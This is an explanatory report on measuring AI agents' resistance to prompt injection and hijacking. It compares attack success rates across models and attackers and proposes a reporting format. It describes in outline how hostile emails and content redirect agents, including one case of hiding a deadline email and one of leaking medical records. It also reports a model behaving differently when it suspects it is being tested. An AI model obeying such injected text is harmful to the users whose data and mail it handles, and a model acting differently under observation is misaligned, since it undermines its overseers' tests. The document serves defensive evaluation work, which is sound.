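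*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), first published on 17 January 2025, shows how much more often attacks can succeed when they are developed for a specific model. CAISI staff tested an agent running on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich with simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and came across text that directed it to a harmful one. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the model dates from October 2024.

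Both figures come from the same model and unchanged system in the simulated office, and each is the result of a single attack, not an average over many. The team developed its attacks on one random set of user tasks and measured them on another, so the 81% does not come from tuning the attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

In a separate part of the evaluation, CAISI repeated attacks for five tasks 25 times each, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have risen to almost 100%, so success rates must have differed between tasks. For example, single-attempt rates of 100%, 95%, 80%, 10% and 0% also average 57%, but would give about 79% after 25 attempts. Testers should therefore calculate a persistent attacker's chance of success for each task rather than from the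 overall average. The tasks also differ in their consequences, since one was to send a harmless email and another was to run a malicious program.

In Gray Swan's later competition, participants could adapt their attacks to what they saw. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants broke all 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, but none of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5.

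An assessor who collects attacks from weak models can make a strong model look immune. This can happen with the 95 attacks the researchers published, which succeeded against Qwen but did not transfer to any closed model. Running only those attacks against a closed model would probably give a success rate near zero, because the researchers chose them for that property. They offer tests on the larger set of attacks on request.

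The results for 2026 models depend just as much on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each one. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports these success rates per attempt, with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection detectors |
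|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. The detectors helped a good deal, but even with them on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

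Anthropic fairly calls this test highly permissive. Gray Swan, unlike the NIST team, trained the attacker on the same scenarios used to test it, and a real attacker who sent 200 hostile messages might well attract attention. In another test, with ten attempts at each of 110 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Treating each scenario as one independent trial gives an upper bound of 2.7% on the success rate. But the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the bound doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the new safeguards.

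An assessor who needs a single number should use the result from the attacker closest to the one in the main claim. For the email assistant, that means someone who can send 100 emails and see any replies, but can't inspect the company's settings. The result against a stronger attacker is still worth reporting as a warning about attacks that may become easier later.

### Narrow scenarios

An attack success rate measured in one setting may not apply to another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without extra safeguards. When it operated a graphical interface, also without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The 78.6% probably means that the attacker eventually succeeded in 11 of 14 scenarios, since Anthropic's later tests of this kind used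 14.

An attack's success rate also depends on its route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% when a user types the attack and 3.77% when it arrives in content the agent reads. A company with an email assistant needs the second figure, which is about 75 times as high. TechRepublic adds that neither figure is the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability also depends on how often attackers try, what the agent can reach and what other safeguards the company has.

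Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. The bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the participants, and it does not cover attacks that develop over several exchanges. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), on an earlier Gray Swan competition, describes such an attack, which made an assistant disclose another patient's medical records.

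The test may also cover a narrower harm than the one the owner fears. In one of the competition's email scenarios, a spoofed marketing message makes the assistant mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The email assistant's hold on outgoing mail would not stop this. Users could still miss deadlines even if the company's main claim were true, so the company would need a second claim about what the assistant does inside the mailbox.

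### Model updates

A test result applies to the version tested, and a product's name may not identify that version. When a safety classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, so the 9.26% in the table mostly measures Opus 4.8. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but those requests are not a random sample, because the classifier had diverted the others.

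Anthropic published these results on 1 September. The next version, Fable 5.2, was out by 10 November and still sent blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An assessor using the September figures in December would have results for a superseded main model and a current fallback model.

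Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend running security tests automatically whenever a system changes, and blocking a release if the unsafe action rate rises by more than two percentage points. With 100 trials per version, however, an agent whose true rate stays at 2% would fail the check about one time in ten by chance. Detecting a real rise from 2% to 4% with 80% probability, while keeping false alarms to 5%, takes roughly 900 trials of each version.

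The assurance case needs updating too. Anthropic reviews its risk argument for each new model by recording what has changed since the previous model. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likes this approach but worries that it can leave an old argument in place after it has stopped being credible, because each change looks too small to matter. A company could guard against this by deciding in advance which results would make it withdraw a claim, and by having someone new rewrite the case from scratch once a year.

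Benchmarks change as well. The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, while Anthropic's September document gives 4.8%. Gray Swan's new attacks are the most likely reason for the increase. The September figures include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic found that falling back to older models made little difference on this benchmark. A reader who doesn't know which version of the benchmark was used could conclude that the model had become less secure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the underlying competition between late 2025 and August 2026, so the benchmark will probably change again.

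### Errors in the test

Testers make mistakes. NIST's staff had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. The label matters because, in the corrected tests of graphical interfaces, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.18% of attempts with reasoning and 3.57% without it.

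The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also be wrong. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and 50 succeed. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes, it adds about 100 false successes and triples the measured rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. Missing real successes is the more dangerous error when a test records no successes. If the judge catches only 80% of them, the upper bound on the success rate from 300 trials rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

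Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise testers never to let the system under test grade itself. They prefer exact checks, such as whether a message left the mail server, and suggest that people review 10% to 20% of automatic judgements. For the email assistant, the tester could put a unique harmless code in each confidential file and search outgoing mail for the codes. This would miss messages that paraphrased a file, so someone should also read a sample of the outgoing mail.

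A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, except the version of the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testers can reduce the problem by using a realistic mailbox with months of ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to the email assistant's 300 clean trials.

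A successful attack is easier to interpret than a clean result. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its benchmark *FrontierBreach* is the only one known to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but even one reproducible success would show that clean results on other benchmarks did not mean the model was immune.

### A format for the report

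An assessment is easier to follow if each statement about the system's security has one of four labels. The table applies these labels to the email assistant, and its details are invented except in the last row.

| Label | Example | Details to record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The assistant must hold every message to an outside address until the user approves it. | Source and version; who adopted it; whether it is mandatory |
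| Expert judgement | The 60 planted drafts are about as convincing as those a real attacker would produce. | Who judged; their reasons; what would change their mind |
| Test result | On 24 November 2026, the model in version 4.1 obeyed none of 300 hostile emails. The 95% upper bound is 1% for attacks of this kind. | Version, settings and tools; the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts; who or what judged success |
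| Incident record | In 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could extract internal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. | Source; date; whether it was a real attack or a demonstration; how the affected system differs |

A sentence that seems to need two labels, such as "The assistant follows OWASP guidance and resists prompt injection", should become two statements. If nobody tested the assistant's resistance to prompt injection, the author should delete the second statement.

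The labels also show which numbers are judgements, even when they look like measurements. In the chatbot trial, the 15% success rate after the repairs is a test result, but the new likelihood score of 2 is an expert judgement. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz define likelihood by the tools and skill an attacker needs. Their scale has no rule for converting a success rate into a score, so another assessor could accept the 15% result and still give the chatbot a likelihood score of 3.

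The detail column should be complete enough for someone else to repeat the test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list includes the agent's version, its tools, fingerprints of its prompts and policies, and the random seeds. An assessor testing a hosted product may be unable to get all of these, and should then record which were unavailable, along with the date and time of every trial.

The main claim gets the label "expert judgement", even if every supporting statement is a test result, because someone had to decide that the tests resemble future attacks. The report should name that person and give a deadline for the company to review the decision.
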